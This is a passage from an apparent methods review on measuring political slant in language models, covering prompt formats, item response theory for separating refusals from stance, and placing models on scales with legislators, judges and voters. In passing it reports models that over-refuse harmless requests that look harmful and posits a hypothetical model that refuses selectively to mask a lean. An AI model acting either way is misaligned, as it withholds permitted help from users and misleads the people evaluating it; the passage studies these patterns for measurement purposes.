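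On average, answers moved towards the political side associated with the term used in the question. This is more serious than random instability because, if a writer prefers one side's vocabulary, adding more of their questions won't average the effect out. But the terms are not exact synonyms. "Illegal" describes the migrants' conduct in a way that "undocumented" does not, so some of the shift may be a reasonable response to a slightly different question.

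### Prompts based on real requests

Few people ask a chatbot to choose between *agree* and *strongly agree*. IssueBench, which supplied the Swedish study's six stance labels, tests models on the kind of request people make. Röttger and colleagues extracted 3,916 writing templates, such as a request for a blog post, and 212 political issues from logs of real conversations. They wrote neutral, positive and negative versions of each issue and combined these with the templates to make 2.49 million prompts. They tested models on 1,000 of the templates, so each result averages over 1,000 wordings of the instruction.

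The eight models Röttger and colleagues tested in late 2024 often took a side without being told to. When the issues were worded neutrally, at least half of GPT-4o-mini's texts had the same label on 180 of the 212 issues, and on 111 of those the label was for or against. Some of the 111 are issues such as domestic violence, where hardly anyone would want balance. But the model also wrote favourably about gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions, while staying neutral on the ethics of abortion. The largest model from each of the four families was closer to Democratic than to Republican voters on all but three of the 20 issues for which the researchers had data on US voters. Those 20 issues may not be representative of American politics.

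The thousand templates average out the effect of the instruction's wording, but each issue still has only one neutral wording, and its phrasing is limited because it must fit into every template. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, August 2026) tested whether this affects the result. It compared 2,700 templated prompts with 2,700 that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote using real user messages as examples. Both sets covered six topics and included requests for writing help, information and opinions. Human raters found the synthetic prompts about as realistic as real ones and the templated prompts less so. Three judge models then scored each answer from −2 to +2, with opposing sides of the issue at the two ends.

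GPT 5.4 mini's answers to neutral prompts averaged 0.48 points from the middle when the prompts were templated and 0.07 when they were synthetic. The gap was largest for requests for writing help on climate change, where the model scored −1.56 with templates and −0.06 with synthetic prompts (a negative score means the answer favoured urgent action). The template referred to "the climate change and the appropriate policy response", which presupposes that some response is appropriate. Climate change and the war in Ukraine accounted for 85% of the total gap, so the choice of method made little difference for neutral prompts on the other four topics. Grok 4.3 showed a similar pattern.

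Chalkidis concludes that templates overstate a model's leaning. This is convincing for the climate wording, but it treats the synthetic prompts as the standard, and they may also skew the answers. One of them, a question about what a fair solution acceptable to both Israelis and Palestinians would look like, strongly invites a balanced answer. It is fairer to conclude that the two sets measure responses to different questions, and that the synthetic ones are probably closer to what users type.

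The low score of 0.07 is also hard to interpret. As Chalkidis points out, the "neutral" code covers answers that present both sides evenly, decline to commit or are ambivalent. One-sided answers that lean in opposite directions can also cancel out, as on the Compass. The study recorded outright refusals separately but did not distinguish the other forms of neutrality, so it can't show whether the synthetic prompts led to more balanced answers or more evasive ones.

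### Is the left lean an artefact of the format?

*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) extends the argument against forced choice. In an agree-or-disagree quiz, a model can't answer that both sides have good arguments, so it has to pick one. Its default choices may happen to match what the quiz codes as progressive. Tam argues that if the same model gives balanced answers whenever it is free to, the left lean in earlier studies may be an artefact of the format rather than evidence of an underlying political orientation.

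Tam tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024, before and after alignment training, which turns a base model into an instruction-tuned one. Tam gave both versions 84 sentence openings, such as "Abortion access in America should be...", along with non-political ones about things like cooking steak. The base model often produced partisan continuations, some left-leaning, such as that abortion access is a right, and some right-leaning, such as that Medicare for All is a disaster. The instruction-tuned model's output described abortion as a complex and sensitive topic and listed arguments on each side. Tam describes this model's output as neutral across all 84 prompts.

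Tam also measured both versions on an internal partisan scale. In earlier work, a statistical model learned to distinguish Republican from Democratic tweets by members of Congress, using the values $h$ that Llama computes partway through processing a text. This gives a direction $\hat\omega$, and a text's partisan score is $s = h \cdot \hat\omega$, where higher means more Republican. The base model's scores on the 84 prompts ranged from −0.50 to 1.25. After alignment training they ranged from −0.01 to 0.39, and their standard deviation fell from 0.235 to 0.07.

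The narrower spread shows that the tuned model processes these prompts more uniformly, but it reveals little about political direction. Tam derived the scale from the tuned model and warns that the base model's scores have no clear partisan meaning. Even the tuned model's scores are hard to interpret, because they average 0.169, which is on the Republican side, although its text is neutral. Tam traces about two thirds of that offset to a constant inherited from the collection of tweets. A smaller part comes from a feature that responds to formal, list-like writing, which was more common among Republicans in the tweets, so even a scale built from a model's internals can partly measure style instead of politics.

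The larger problem is that Tam did not give the same model a forced-choice quiz, so the paper doesn't show that the lean appears in one format and disappears in the other. Röttger and colleagues tested this model in open-ended writing for IssueBench. When the issues were worded neutrally, most of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's responses were neutral on 55 of the 212 issues and took the same side on 100. Some of those 100 are uncontroversial, and the wording of the issues may have pushed responses on others to one side. Still, freedom to hedge was clearly not enough to make this model neutral. Sentence openings may draw out more balance than requests for essays do. The Washington Post's test found that newer chatbots also lean left in many written answers.

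If a model answers consistently when forced to choose, its answers are also evidence about the model itself. A lean produced by the format alone would come from the position of the options or a habit of agreeing, so reversing the options and the statements should remove it. But Gemma 3 27B still leaned left after Debevc and colleagues averaged out the option order, and most of the instruction-tuned models that Faulborn and colleagues tested leaned left when the test included reversed statements.

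Tam distinguishes a bias towards liberal positions from defaults that merely correlate with them. If slant means a pattern in the positions a model expresses, those defaults are a slant, at least when the model has to choose. Tam is right that a forced-choice score doesn't show how the model behaves when it doesn't have to choose.

### What each format is evidence of

| Format | What the model cannot do | What the score is evidence of |
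|---|---|---|
| Forced multiple choice | Decline or qualify | The side it picks when it must pick one |
| Multiple choice with a way to decline | Qualify | How often it takes a side, and which side it takes on those items |
| Writing that must take a stance | Stay neutral | The side it argues for when the user leaves the choice to it |
| Free writing on a neutrally worded topic | (No restriction) | The mix of positions and hedging that such a request produces |
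| Writing for a side the user names | Choose the side | Compliance, and slant only in comparison with the opposite request |

Forced-choice tests resemble some real uses of language models. Some users demand a one-word answer, and companies use models to rate or sort texts with a fixed list of labels. Open-ended answers are better evidence of what a model will write for someone who asks for help with an essay. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend matching each test to a particular use and limiting conclusions to that use.

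The comparison in the last row of the table is necessary because models mostly write what users ask for. In the study by Chalkidis, GPT 5.4 mini scored −1.98, almost the maximum, when asked for texts in favour of urgent climate action. When asked for texts for the other side, it scored only +0.73 with templates and +1.00 with synthetic prompts. Neither side's scores would reveal a slant alone, but together they suggest that the model qualifies the case against urgent action more than the case for it. The requests for the two sides may also have differed in strength, which Chalkidis did not check.

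Results from one format only partly carry over to another. For the seven open-weight models in *Framing the Narrative*, multiple-choice and written scores correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same side in 70.6% of matched cases. Debevc and colleagues report that letting a model write an answer before it chooses an option also changes its Compass coordinates, although their strict comparison had only 12 matched prompts per model. If a model picks left-wing options when forced to choose but writes balanced essays, the two results don't conflict. Its users will mostly encounter the lean when they insist on a short answer.

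## Statistical models that treat declining and taking sides as two traits

Every scoring rule described so far reduces a language model's answers to one number, which depends both on how often the model takes a side and on which side it takes. Researchers can estimate the two separately with item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing. These models calculate the probability of each answer from a trait of the respondent and the properties of the question. The trait is *latent*, meaning that researchers can't observe it directly and have to estimate it from many answers.

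### The probability of one answer

The most common version is the two-parameter logistic model (2PL). For respondent $i$ and item $j$,

$$P(x_{ij}=1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_i-b_j)}}.$$

In a maths test, $x=1$ is a correct answer and $\theta$ is ability. In a political quiz, $x=1$ can stand for a right-leaning answer and $\theta$ for how far right the respondent's answers lean. An item's *difficulty*, $b$, is the value of $\theta$ at which both answers are equally likely, so an item has a high difficulty if only the far right gives the right-leaning answer. Its *discrimination*, $a$, is how sharply the probability of $x=1$ changes around that point.

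Suppose an item states that low taxes matter more than good public services, with $a=2$ and $b=1.5$, and a language model has $\theta=1$. Then $a(\theta-b)=-1$, and the model agrees with probability $1/(1+e^{1}) = 1/3.72 = 0.27$. A model with $\theta=2$ would agree with probability 0.73. If the discrimination $a$ were only 0.5, the probabilities would be 0.44 and 0.56, and an answer to this item would reveal little about either model.

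IRT therefore gives more weight to items that separate respondents well. Under the 2PL, the estimate of $\theta$ depends on the weighted sum $\sum_j a_j x_{ij}$. The weights $a_j$ are estimated from the data, whereas the makers of the Political Compass fixed theirs in advance. IRT also accounts for item difficulty, so it can compare respondents who answered different items, which is useful when some language models decline to answer many of them.

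The zero point has no political meaning, however. Adding the same number to every $\theta$ and every $b$ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so researchers set zero by convention, often at the average of the respondents in the study. With that convention, a chatbot that scores 0 in a sample of left-leaning chatbots is itself left-leaning.

### Ordered answers

Four levels of agreement need a model for ordered answers. One option is the generalized partial credit model (GPCM), which treats an answer as the result of steps between neighbouring options. Number the options from 0 (*strongly disagree*) to 3 (*strongly agree*) on an item where agreement is right-leaning. For a respondent who gives one of two neighbouring answers, $k-1$ or $k$, the probability of the higher one is a 2PL curve with its own threshold $b_k$. Putting the steps together gives

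$$P(x=k) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_{v=1}^{k} a(\theta-b_v)\right)}{\sum_{c=0}^{3}\exp\left(\sum_{v=1}^{c} a(\theta-b_v)\right)},$$

where the empty sum for $k=0$ equals zero. Here is the calculation for $\theta=1$, $a=1$ and thresholds of −1, 0.5 and 2.

| Answer | Sum of steps | Exponential | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 0 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Disagree | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.29 |
| Agree | 2.0 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 12.18 | 0.49 |
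| Strongly agree | 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.18 |

The thresholds can be unevenly spaced and can differ between items, so the GPCM doesn't assume that the step from *agree* to *strongly agree* is as large as the step from *disagree* to *agree*. But each item's thresholds are the same for every respondent. If a language model avoids the *strongly* options as a matter of style, its milder answers therefore make the GPCM estimate a more moderate position. A GPCM would probably have moved Gemma 3 27B towards the middle in its centrist role, just as the Political Compass did.

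### How Wachter and colleagues separated the two

Wachter and colleagues applied both statistical models to language models, using one to measure their tendency to decline to answer and the other to measure their political position. They started from a psychological scale of social and economic conservatism and collected statements on 17 subtopics, such as taxation, gun rights and patriotism. They revised the statements after eight experts and peers had rated each one, which produced 105 items.

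The researchers then needed respondents whose politics they knew, so they made three versions each of GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.2 1B: one unmodified, one trained further on liberal texts, and one trained further on conservative texts. During the test, the trained versions also had a standing instruction to answer in line with liberal or conservative principles. The unmodified versions were told only that they were conversational assistants.

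Each of the six models was asked how far it agreed with each item, and answered 105 times per item in its own words. A judge model, Mistral Small, sorted the replies into four levels of agreement or *prefer not to answer*. Wachter and colleagues fitted a two-parameter logistic model (2PL) to whether a reply was classed as *prefer not to answer*, and then a generalized partial credit model (GPCM) to the replies that took a position.

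The table shows the share of replies that the judge classified as *prefer not to answer* and the average number of items left for estimating position.

| Respondent | Declined | Items answered per run, of 105 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 92.55% | 7.8 |
| Left-GPT | 0.42% | 104.6 |
| Right-GPT | 1.66% | 103.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.02% | 47.2 |
| Left-Llama | 3.54% | 101.3 |
| Right-Llama | 12.56% | 91.8 |

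The unmodified versions fell between their left-trained and right-trained counterparts on position. Wachter and colleagues concluded from this result and the high rates of declining that off-the-shelf models such as ChatGPT are far less biased than earlier studies had claimed.

Both formulas in the paper contain errors. The denominator is $1-\exp(\cdot)$ but should be the standard $1+\exp(\cdot)$. With the minus sign, the first example above would give a probability of 0.58 instead of 0.27, and a respondent one unit further right would have a probability of −1.58. The printed GPCM also conditions on the answer being *at least* category $j$, when it should condition on the answer being one of two neighbouring categories. Wachter and colleagues fitted the models with established software, so these are probably errors in the write-up that did not affect the estimates.

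### Does declining make a model less biased?

The first-stage $\theta$ measures avoidance, although the paper describes it as a score for "ideological bias". Left-GPT and Right-GPT have opposite politics but decline at almost identical rates, so they sit close together at one end of the scale, with ChatGPT at the other. The claim that ChatGPT is less biased depends mostly on this score, which doesn't measure whether a model leans left or right.

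The second stage does measure direction, but for ChatGPT it has about eight answers per run to work with. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, give the standard formula for how much a 2PL item contributes to the precision of $\theta$:

$$I_j(\theta) = a_j^2\,P_j(\theta)\,\big(1-P_j(\theta)\big), \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_j I_j(\theta)}}.$$

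A two-option item with a discrimination of 1 contributes at most 0.25 units of information. The standard error is therefore at least 0.71 with eight such items and 0.20 with 105, on a scale where respondents typically differ by about 1. Items with four ordered options are more informative, but the standard error from a run with eight answers would still be about 3.6 times that from a complete run of 105.

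Averaging over the 105 runs reduces this error, since ChatGPT gave roughly 820 usable answers in total. But averaging can't make up for the items that ChatGPT never or almost never answered. If those were the contested items, its position score is based mostly on its answers to uncontroversial ones.

Some ways of estimating $\theta$ make this worse. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, like many users of IRT, combine the answers with a prior assumption that traits are normally distributed around zero. This stabilizes the estimates by pulling them towards zero, more strongly when there are fewer answers. In the example with a discrimination of 1, it would shrink an estimate based on eight answers by about a third and one based on 105 answers by about 4%. A language model that often declines would therefore look more moderate, just as it does when researchers code its refusals as the midpoint. Wachter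 and colleagues say they computed the avoidance score without such a prior. Any study that scores frequent decliners with IRT should report which estimation method it used.

Scoring between the two trained versions is also weak evidence that a chatbot is balanced. If Left-GPT scores −1.5 and Right-GPT scores +1.5, a chatbot at −0.8 is between them but clearly left of the middle. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that their tool measures bias relative to the trained versions, and that its quality depends heavily on which versions are used. They call the work a pilot study.

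The choice of items is sounder, because agreement is coded as left-leaning on 53 items and right-leaning on 52, so a habit of agreeing with everything should roughly cancel out. A few items look miscoded, though. Agreement counts as left-leaning on the statement that people with higher incomes should have more comfortable access to state-funded healthcare, and on the statement that migrants who are allowed to stay should be grateful. A plain sum would count these answers in the wrong direction, but an IRT model can correct this by estimating a negative discrimination for the item.

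Errors by the judge model would affect both stages, and Wachter and colleagues say its sorting needs validation. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) suggests a way to do part of that validation. It gives each wording of the judge's instructions its own discrimination parameter and thresholds, in a statistical model closely related to the GPCM. If the thresholds move when the wording changes, part of the score comes from the judge's prompt. The same method could test whether a judge is more likely to sort a reply into *prefer not to answer* under one wording than under another.

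Even if every estimate were right, the result would apply to two old language models, one of which, Llama, is very small. The six chatbots in the Swedish study refused 0.9% of writing requests, so GPT-3.5's rate of declining is a poor guide to current systems.

### Why 630 runs are not 630 respondents

Wachter and colleagues followed a rule of thumb that an IRT study needs at least five respondents per item, or 525 in their case. They reached 630 by running six language models 105 times each. But repeated runs of one model give much more similar answers than different people do. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) accepts that runs in fresh chats may be independent draws from one language model's distribution of answers. Counting them as independent participants still inflates the effective sample size and makes the confidence intervals too narrow. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow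 for robust large language model research in psychology*, lists this error, pseudoreplication, as the typical failure at the analysis stage.

A standard approximation for averages shows how large the loss can be. If each of several language models has $m$ runs, and a share $r$ of the variation in scores lies between the models and the rest between runs of the same one, then $n$ runs are worth about

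$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,r}$$

independent respondents. With 630 runs and $m=105$, an $r$ of 0.5 gives 12 respondents and an $r$ of 0.9 gives fewer than 7. The true $r$ for declining is probably high, because the average rates run from below 1% to above 90%.

Six respondents are far too few for this kind of analysis. The second-stage model alone has one discrimination and three thresholds for each of 105 items, or 420 item parameters. These data can mainly show whether an item separates the left-trained versions from the right-trained ones. Wachter and colleagues report an $R^2$ of 0.864 for declining and 0.896 for position, but such a good fit is unsurprising when the data consist of six tight clusters.

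Results from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues suggest that such estimates can be very unstable. They collected one response per item from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks, split the models at random into two halves and fitted a 2PL to each half. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half retained on average only 28% of that discrimination in the other. Adding prior assumptions that rule out extreme values raised this to 68%. Items that divide the respondents perfectly are a particular problem because the fit keeps improving as their discrimination grows towards infinity. Such items are likely to be common when there are only two left-trained and two right-trained respondents.

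Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, show how to use repeated runs without counting them as new respondents. Each language model gets a single $\theta$, and its runs on an item enter as a count. For the first stage of the Wachter study, this would mean recording that respondent $i$ declined item $j$ in $K_{ij}$ of 105 runs, with

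$$K_{ij} \sim \text{Binomial}(105,\,P_{ij}).$$

More runs then make each $P_{ij}$ more precise, but the precision of the item parameters still depends mainly on the number of distinct language models. Takayama and Shimizu treat all of a language model's answers as one cluster when they compute standard errors for the items. They warn that this doesn't account for related language models. Left-GPT, Right-GPT and ChatGPT come from the same parent model, so the number of independent respondents in the Wachter study is arguably closer to two than to six.

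### Estimating both traits together

Fitting the two stages separately ignores any relationship between them. Leaving declined items out of the GPCM assumes that declining reveals nothing further about position, which is false if missingness is nonignorable. In 1983, Lord proposed addressing this by adding a second latent variable for the respondent's "temperament", or propensity to respond, as *A multidimensional latent class IRT model for non-ignorable missing responses* (2014) recounts. *Dealing with nonresponse in survey sampling* (2012) similarly uses the questions a person skips to estimate a latent trait.

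Let $\tau$ be the trait for declining and $\theta$ the trait for position, and write $\sigma(z)$ for $1/(1+e^{-z})$. A simple joint model is

$$P(\text{decline}) = \sigma\big(c_j(\tau_i-d_j)\big), \qquad P(\text{right} \mid \text{answers}) = \sigma\big(a_j(\theta_i-b_j)\big),$$

where $c$ and $d$ are the item's discrimination and difficulty for declining, and $\theta$ and $\tau$ follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. *An IRT-based Model for Omitted and Not-reached Items* (2019) links ability and the tendency to skip test questions in this way. If $\rho$ is zero, estimating the traits together or separately gives much the same positions. Otherwise, the amount that a language model declines is evidence about its position.

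On the tax item above, a language model with $c(\tau-d)=0.5$ declines with probability 0.62. When it does answer, it agrees 27% of the time, so its overall probability is 0.10 for a right-leaning answer and 0.28 for a left-leaning one. If its $\tau$ rises, both of these probabilities shrink in the same proportion and $\theta$ doesn't change. Under midpoint coding, the same rise would move the score towards zero.

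IRTree models extend this idea by splitting each answer into a sequence of choices, with a separate trait for each. The choices can be whether to take a side, which side to take, and how strongly to argue for it. Because strength has its own trait, a mild style is no longer scored as moderation, as it is under the GPCM. In the Swedish study, Grok's 77 texts on a third legal gender had a combined score of −0.459. Grok took a side in 64% of the texts, and of those, 76% opposed the proposal and 63% argued without concessions. Another chatbot could get the same score by taking a side less often but opposing the proposal every time it did.

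### When the joint model can and cannot separate them

The method works best with many language models that vary in both traits and that each answer a fair number of items. When a language model answers few items, its estimated position can depend heavily on $\rho$. Suppose $\rho$ is −0.5, so that language models that decline more tend to lean left, and one with $\tau=2$ has given eight perfectly balanced answers. Without those answers, the joint model's estimate of its position would be $\rho\tau=-1$. Adding the eight answers, each with the precision calculated earlier, moves the estimate to about −0.40. With 50 balanced answers, it would be −0.10. The left lean in both estimates may be a sensible guess, but a regulator or developer should know that it comes entirely from how other language models behave.

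Estimating the correlation between the two traits requires many respondents. Even with perfectly measured traits, an estimated correlation of zero across six language models has a 95% confidence interval from −0.81 to +0.81. With 192 models, the interval narrows to ±0.14. The respondents must also differ in political position, and most chatbots don't differ much. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* placed 66 language models in the same space as Swiss parties, and all fell in one narrow centre-left region. A correlation estimated within that region is weak evidence of how a right-leaning language model would decline to answer.

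The relationship may not be linear either. In the Wachter study, respondents trained to the left or to the right rarely declined, while those in between declined often. The correlation between declining and political position could be close to zero despite this strong dependence. The standing instructions probably caused some of the pattern, but other language models could plausibly show it too. A better joint model would let the probability of declining depend on distance from the middle as well as direction.

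Selective refusal within one language model is harder to handle. In the earlier 40-item example, Model C has no slant and Model D leans left, but their coded answers look alike because C refuses only items on which it would lean right. If their answers match item by item, any statistical model fitted to these data must give C and D the same $\theta$. Model C also violates the joint model's assumption that, once $\tau$ and $\theta$ are known, whether a respondent declines an item is unrelated to the side it would have taken.

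One approach is to vary how readily the language model declines and observe how its responses change. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) does something similar with factual questions. It treats the tendency to refuse a question and the tendency to get it wrong as two correlated normal variables, and uses four prompts that produce different refusal rates. Each correlation implies a different curve relating accuracy to refusal. If a language model's results under all four prompts lie near one curve, the estimated correlation is stable.

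For political items, the researcher would track the share of right-leaning answers among those given. Model D's share is 20% with 15 refusals and remains 20% (8 of 40) when it answers every item. Model C's share rises from 20% to 50% as its refusals disappear. A share that changes as refusals fall therefore suggests that the model refuses selectively, while a constant share suggests that it doesn't. This works only if the prompts change the model's willingness to answer without changing its position. That is a strong assumption, because the wording of an instruction can change Compass scores considerably. The researcher can partly test it by checking whether items answered under every prompt get the same answers each time.

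The trait for declining may also combine several causes. Kabir (2025), in *When Models Refuse*, asked whether models sometimes refuse because they lack capability rather than out of caution. The study compared two small open-weight models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. When Kabir altered the models' internal computations to make their answers more conservative, Gemma gave more conservative answers, but Llama mostly refused more. Kabir then disabled 71 of Gemma's internal features associated with politics, and Gemma refused much more often on most topics. It also sometimes failed to follow instructions, so general damage to the model could explain some of the increase.

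If Kabir is right, two language models can have the same $\tau$ for different reasons, one because it avoids politics and the other because it can't argue the position it was asked to take. Llama's behaviour also suggests that refusal can depend on direction, which the simple joint model can't handle. Kabir nevertheless treated refusals as missing when estimating political positions, so those estimates don't include a separate trait for declining.

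### What exists for the models of 2026

No published study appears to have fitted a joint model of declining to answer and political position to the language models of 2026. In 2025, Ye and colleagues found that most work applying item response theory (IRT) to language models used the standard models for right-or-wrong answers, and had hardly explored models for ordered answers or for several traits at once.

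The closest large application concerns safety. For 134 of their language models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a separate $\theta$ on each of the eight benchmarks and looked for common factors behind them. A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted poorly, while three explained 77%. One of the three was refusal strictness: language models that scored well at refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful, because they refused those too. This factor had almost no correlation (0.01) with truthfulness. Current language models thus seem to differ measurably in their general tendency to refuse, at least for requests that look dangerous. It is unknown whether the stricter models also decline political questions.

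Studies of political slant mostly use simpler methods. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* filled in missing answers with several values and found the centre-left placement with all of them. It had already excluded the four language models that refused most, so the choice of value could have only a limited effect. This check is probably enough for language models that rarely refuse, and it is much easier to explain than a joint model.

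The data in *Clash of Languages* (2026) would suit a statistical model that treats declining and taking sides as two traits. In the study, 11 language models were asked to write for, against or neutrally about 14 topics in several languages, and each gave 6,720 responses. Human checkers confirmed 790 refusals, about 1% of the total, and three language models accounted for 84% of them. Requests to argue against a topic drew 2.86 times as many refusals as requests to argue for it, and every language model with more than one refusal showed the same imbalance. Excluding the refusals didn't change the study's main result, that the prompting language was the largest systematic influence on the language models' positions.

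Because the user names the side, the researcher knows which position each refusal withheld, and this is the information missing for Models C and D. A joint model could include it by adding a term to the equation for declining:

$$P(\text{decline}) = \sigma\big(c_j(\tau_i-d_j) + \delta_i\,s\big),$$

where $s$ is 1 for a request to argue against the topic and 0 for a request to argue for it. A ratio of 2.86 corresponds to a $\delta$ of about 1.05, if the study made equally many requests for each side. The term needs a separate value for each language model, since the combined ratio mostly reflects the three that refused most. "Against" isn't a political side, either. Opposing one proposal can be left-wing and opposing another right-wing, so a researcher would have to code the direction of every topic before reading $\delta$ as slant.

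## Placing models on the same scale as legislators, judges and voters

In the Wachter study, the only respondents were versions of the same two language models. If the respondents also include members of Congress, judges or ordinary voters, a language model's score shows whose answers its own answers resemble. For decades, political scientists have estimated politicians' positions from their votes, and these methods also work on language models that answer the same questions.

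### How votes reveal a position

An *ideal point* is the spot on a political scale where a voter, legislator or judge would most like policy to be. Researchers infer it from the person's choices. In a legislative vote, "yes" and "no" lead to outcomes at different points on the scale, and a legislator usually votes for the one nearer their ideal point.

Let $\theta$ be the legislator's ideal point, $y$ the place of the "yes" outcome and $n$ the place of the "no" outcome. The usual assumption is quadratic loss, which means that an outcome gets worse with the square of its distance from the ideal point. The legislator's preference for "yes" is then

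$$(\theta-n)^2-(\theta-y)^2 = 2(y-n)\left(\theta-\frac{y+n}{2}\right).$$

The $\theta^2$ terms cancel, so the preference is a straight line in $\theta$. Real legislators are less predictable than this, so the model adds random errors. If the difference between the errors follows a logistic distribution with scale $s$, the probability of a "yes" is

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}, \qquad a=\frac{2(y-n)}{s}, \qquad b=\frac{y+n}{2}.$$

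This is the two-parameter logistic model from the previous section. The difficulty $b$ is the midpoint between the two outcomes, and the discrimination $a$ grows as the outcomes move apart. *Uncertainty-Aware Ideal Point Estimation via Variational EM with Pólya-Gamma Identity* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) derives the model this way. *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data* (Clinton, Jackman and Rivers, 2004) uses the same derivation with normally distributed errors, which give a curve of nearly the same shape.

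Suppose that "yes" leads to an outcome at 1 and "no" to one at −0.5, with $s=1$. A legislator at 0.5 is 0.5 units from the "yes" outcome and 1 unit from the "no" outcome. Their preference for "yes" is $1^2-0.5^2=0.75$, so they vote "yes" with probability 0.68.

NOMINATE, probably the best-known method for Congress, replaces quadratic loss with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) utility curve. *The Structure of Utility in Spatial Models of Voting* (Carroll, Lewis and colleagues, 2012) describes quadratic and Gaussian utility as the two most common assumptions. Their predictions differ most for legislators far from both outcomes. Quadratic loss implies that these legislators almost always choose the nearer outcome, because the gap between the two losses grows with distance. With a Gaussian curve, both outcomes give them almost no utility, so the gap shrinks and their votes are harder to predict. The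 W-NOMINATE version also keeps every legislator's position between −1 and +1.

Both methods can misplace people at the extremes. A far-left legislator may vote against a Democratic bill because it does too little, and so vote with Republicans who think it does too much. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2020) argue that this is why standard methods place three members of the "squad", a group of left-wing House Democrats, on the conservative side of their party. A language model that rejected bills for being too weak would look more moderate than it is for the same reason.

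### Abstentions, refusals and the pull towards zero

Clinton and Jackman (2009) treat abstentions as missing at random, meaning that, given the observed votes, whether a legislator abstains doesn't depend on how they would have voted. This assumption does little harm for legislators who rarely abstain, but it is much stronger for a language model that often declines to answer. It is false for a model like Model C, which refuses only when its answer would lean right.

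Methods also differ in whether they estimate positions for people who cast few votes. When Clinton and colleagues analysed the 106th House of Representatives, W-NOMINATE produced no estimate for Livingston, a Louisiana Republican who had resigned after 19 votes, but their own Bayesian method did.

Bayesian methods also use a prior assumption like the one in the previous section, which pulls estimates towards zero. By default, MCMCpack's *Markov Chain Monte Carlo for One Dimensional Item Response Theory Model* assumes that ideal points follow a standard normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. This prior counts as one unit of information. If each answer adds 0.25 units, the estimate after $k$ answers is approximately

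$$\hat\theta_{\text{Bayes}} = \frac{0.25k}{0.25k+1}\,\hat\theta_{\text{answers}},$$

where $\hat\theta_{\text{answers}}$ is the position that the answers alone would suggest.

Suppose two language models take a 40-item quiz, and each model's answers suggest a position of −1.0. The prior is centered at zero and has 1 unit of information. The first model answers every item, which gives 10 units of information, so its estimate moves only to −0.91. The second answers 4 items and refuses the other 36, which gives 1 unit, so its estimate moves halfway to zero, to −0.50. The second model looks about half as slanted, although its answers lean just as far left. Its standard error is larger (0.71 against 0.30), but a chart that shows only the estimates would omit this.

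Clinton and colleagues found that the choice of prior rarely mattered in their applications, because legislators cast hundreds of votes. Political quizzes for language models usually have far fewer questions.

### A study of 43 language models

*Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with legislators, judges and voters. A 2026 revision expanded the study from 31 models to 43, although no comparison includes all 43.

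| Comparison group | People | Language models | Items | Options | Scaling method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | 1,327 | 42 | 1,221 bills | Yay, Nay, Abstain | W-NOMINATE |
| Supreme Court | 16 | 40 | 1,749 cases | Side A, Side B, Neither | Bayesian item response model |
| Voters | 60,000 | 41 | 46 survey questions | Support, Oppose | Principal components |

The prompts told the models to pretend to be a member of the House, a Supreme Court judge or a US voter. The voter scale comes from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of answers that best captures how respondents differ. That sum explained 32% of the variation, so a voter's position on the scale leaves out most of how their answers differ from other people's.

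Aldahoul and colleagues don't explain how they coded "Abstain". For the court cases they used MCMCpack, which accepts only two answers or a missing value, so they presumably treated "Neither" as missing. They left eight of the 40 language models out of the figure because these answered "Neither" in more than half of the cases, so the figure underrepresents models that often give that answer. One reason to exclude them is that whether a model picks a side in a case may depend on which side it would pick, but this could also affect a model that answered "Neither" 45% of the time. The pull of the prior isn't a good reason, because at 0.25 units per case, a model that answered half of the cases would lose less than 1% of its score.

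### Results for each comparison group

When placed on the same scale as members of Congress, most language models fall between the two parties on the main axis, and together they cover nearly the whole gap. Aldahoul and colleagues also report that the models are very liberal on a second axis, which political scientists often associate with civil rights. But their description is inconsistent, because they identify the upper end of this axis as conservative and place most models well above the Republicans. Until someone resolves this, only the main axis is informative.

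*Supreme Court.* Every language model in the figure is to the left of Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kennedy, and a few are further left than Justice Jackson. But a simpler comparison in the same paper shows that most models agree about equally often with Republican and Democratic appointees. The discrepancy may arise because 40 of the 56 respondents are language models, so the scale may partly reflect how the models differ from each other or from judges in general. A cleaner approach would be to estimate the properties of each case from the justices' votes alone and then place the models on the resulting scale.

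Compared with voters, every language model is on the Democratic side. GPT-4o, GLM 5 Turbo, Nemotron 3 120B and Gemma 27B are considerably more liberal than the average voter who identifies as a strong Democrat. The least liberal models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, are slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat.

The order of the models also changes between scales and between versions of the study. GLM 5 Turbo is among the most conservative language models on the legislator scale and among the most liberal on the voter scale. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, was the most conservative on the court scale in the 2025 version but is among the most liberal in the revision, which added many more cases and the "Neither" option. When the researchers shuffled the answer options for the bills, Llama's answers agreed with each other no more often than chance, so its position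 on the legislator scale probably means little.

### Why the same models look moderate in Congress and liberal among voters

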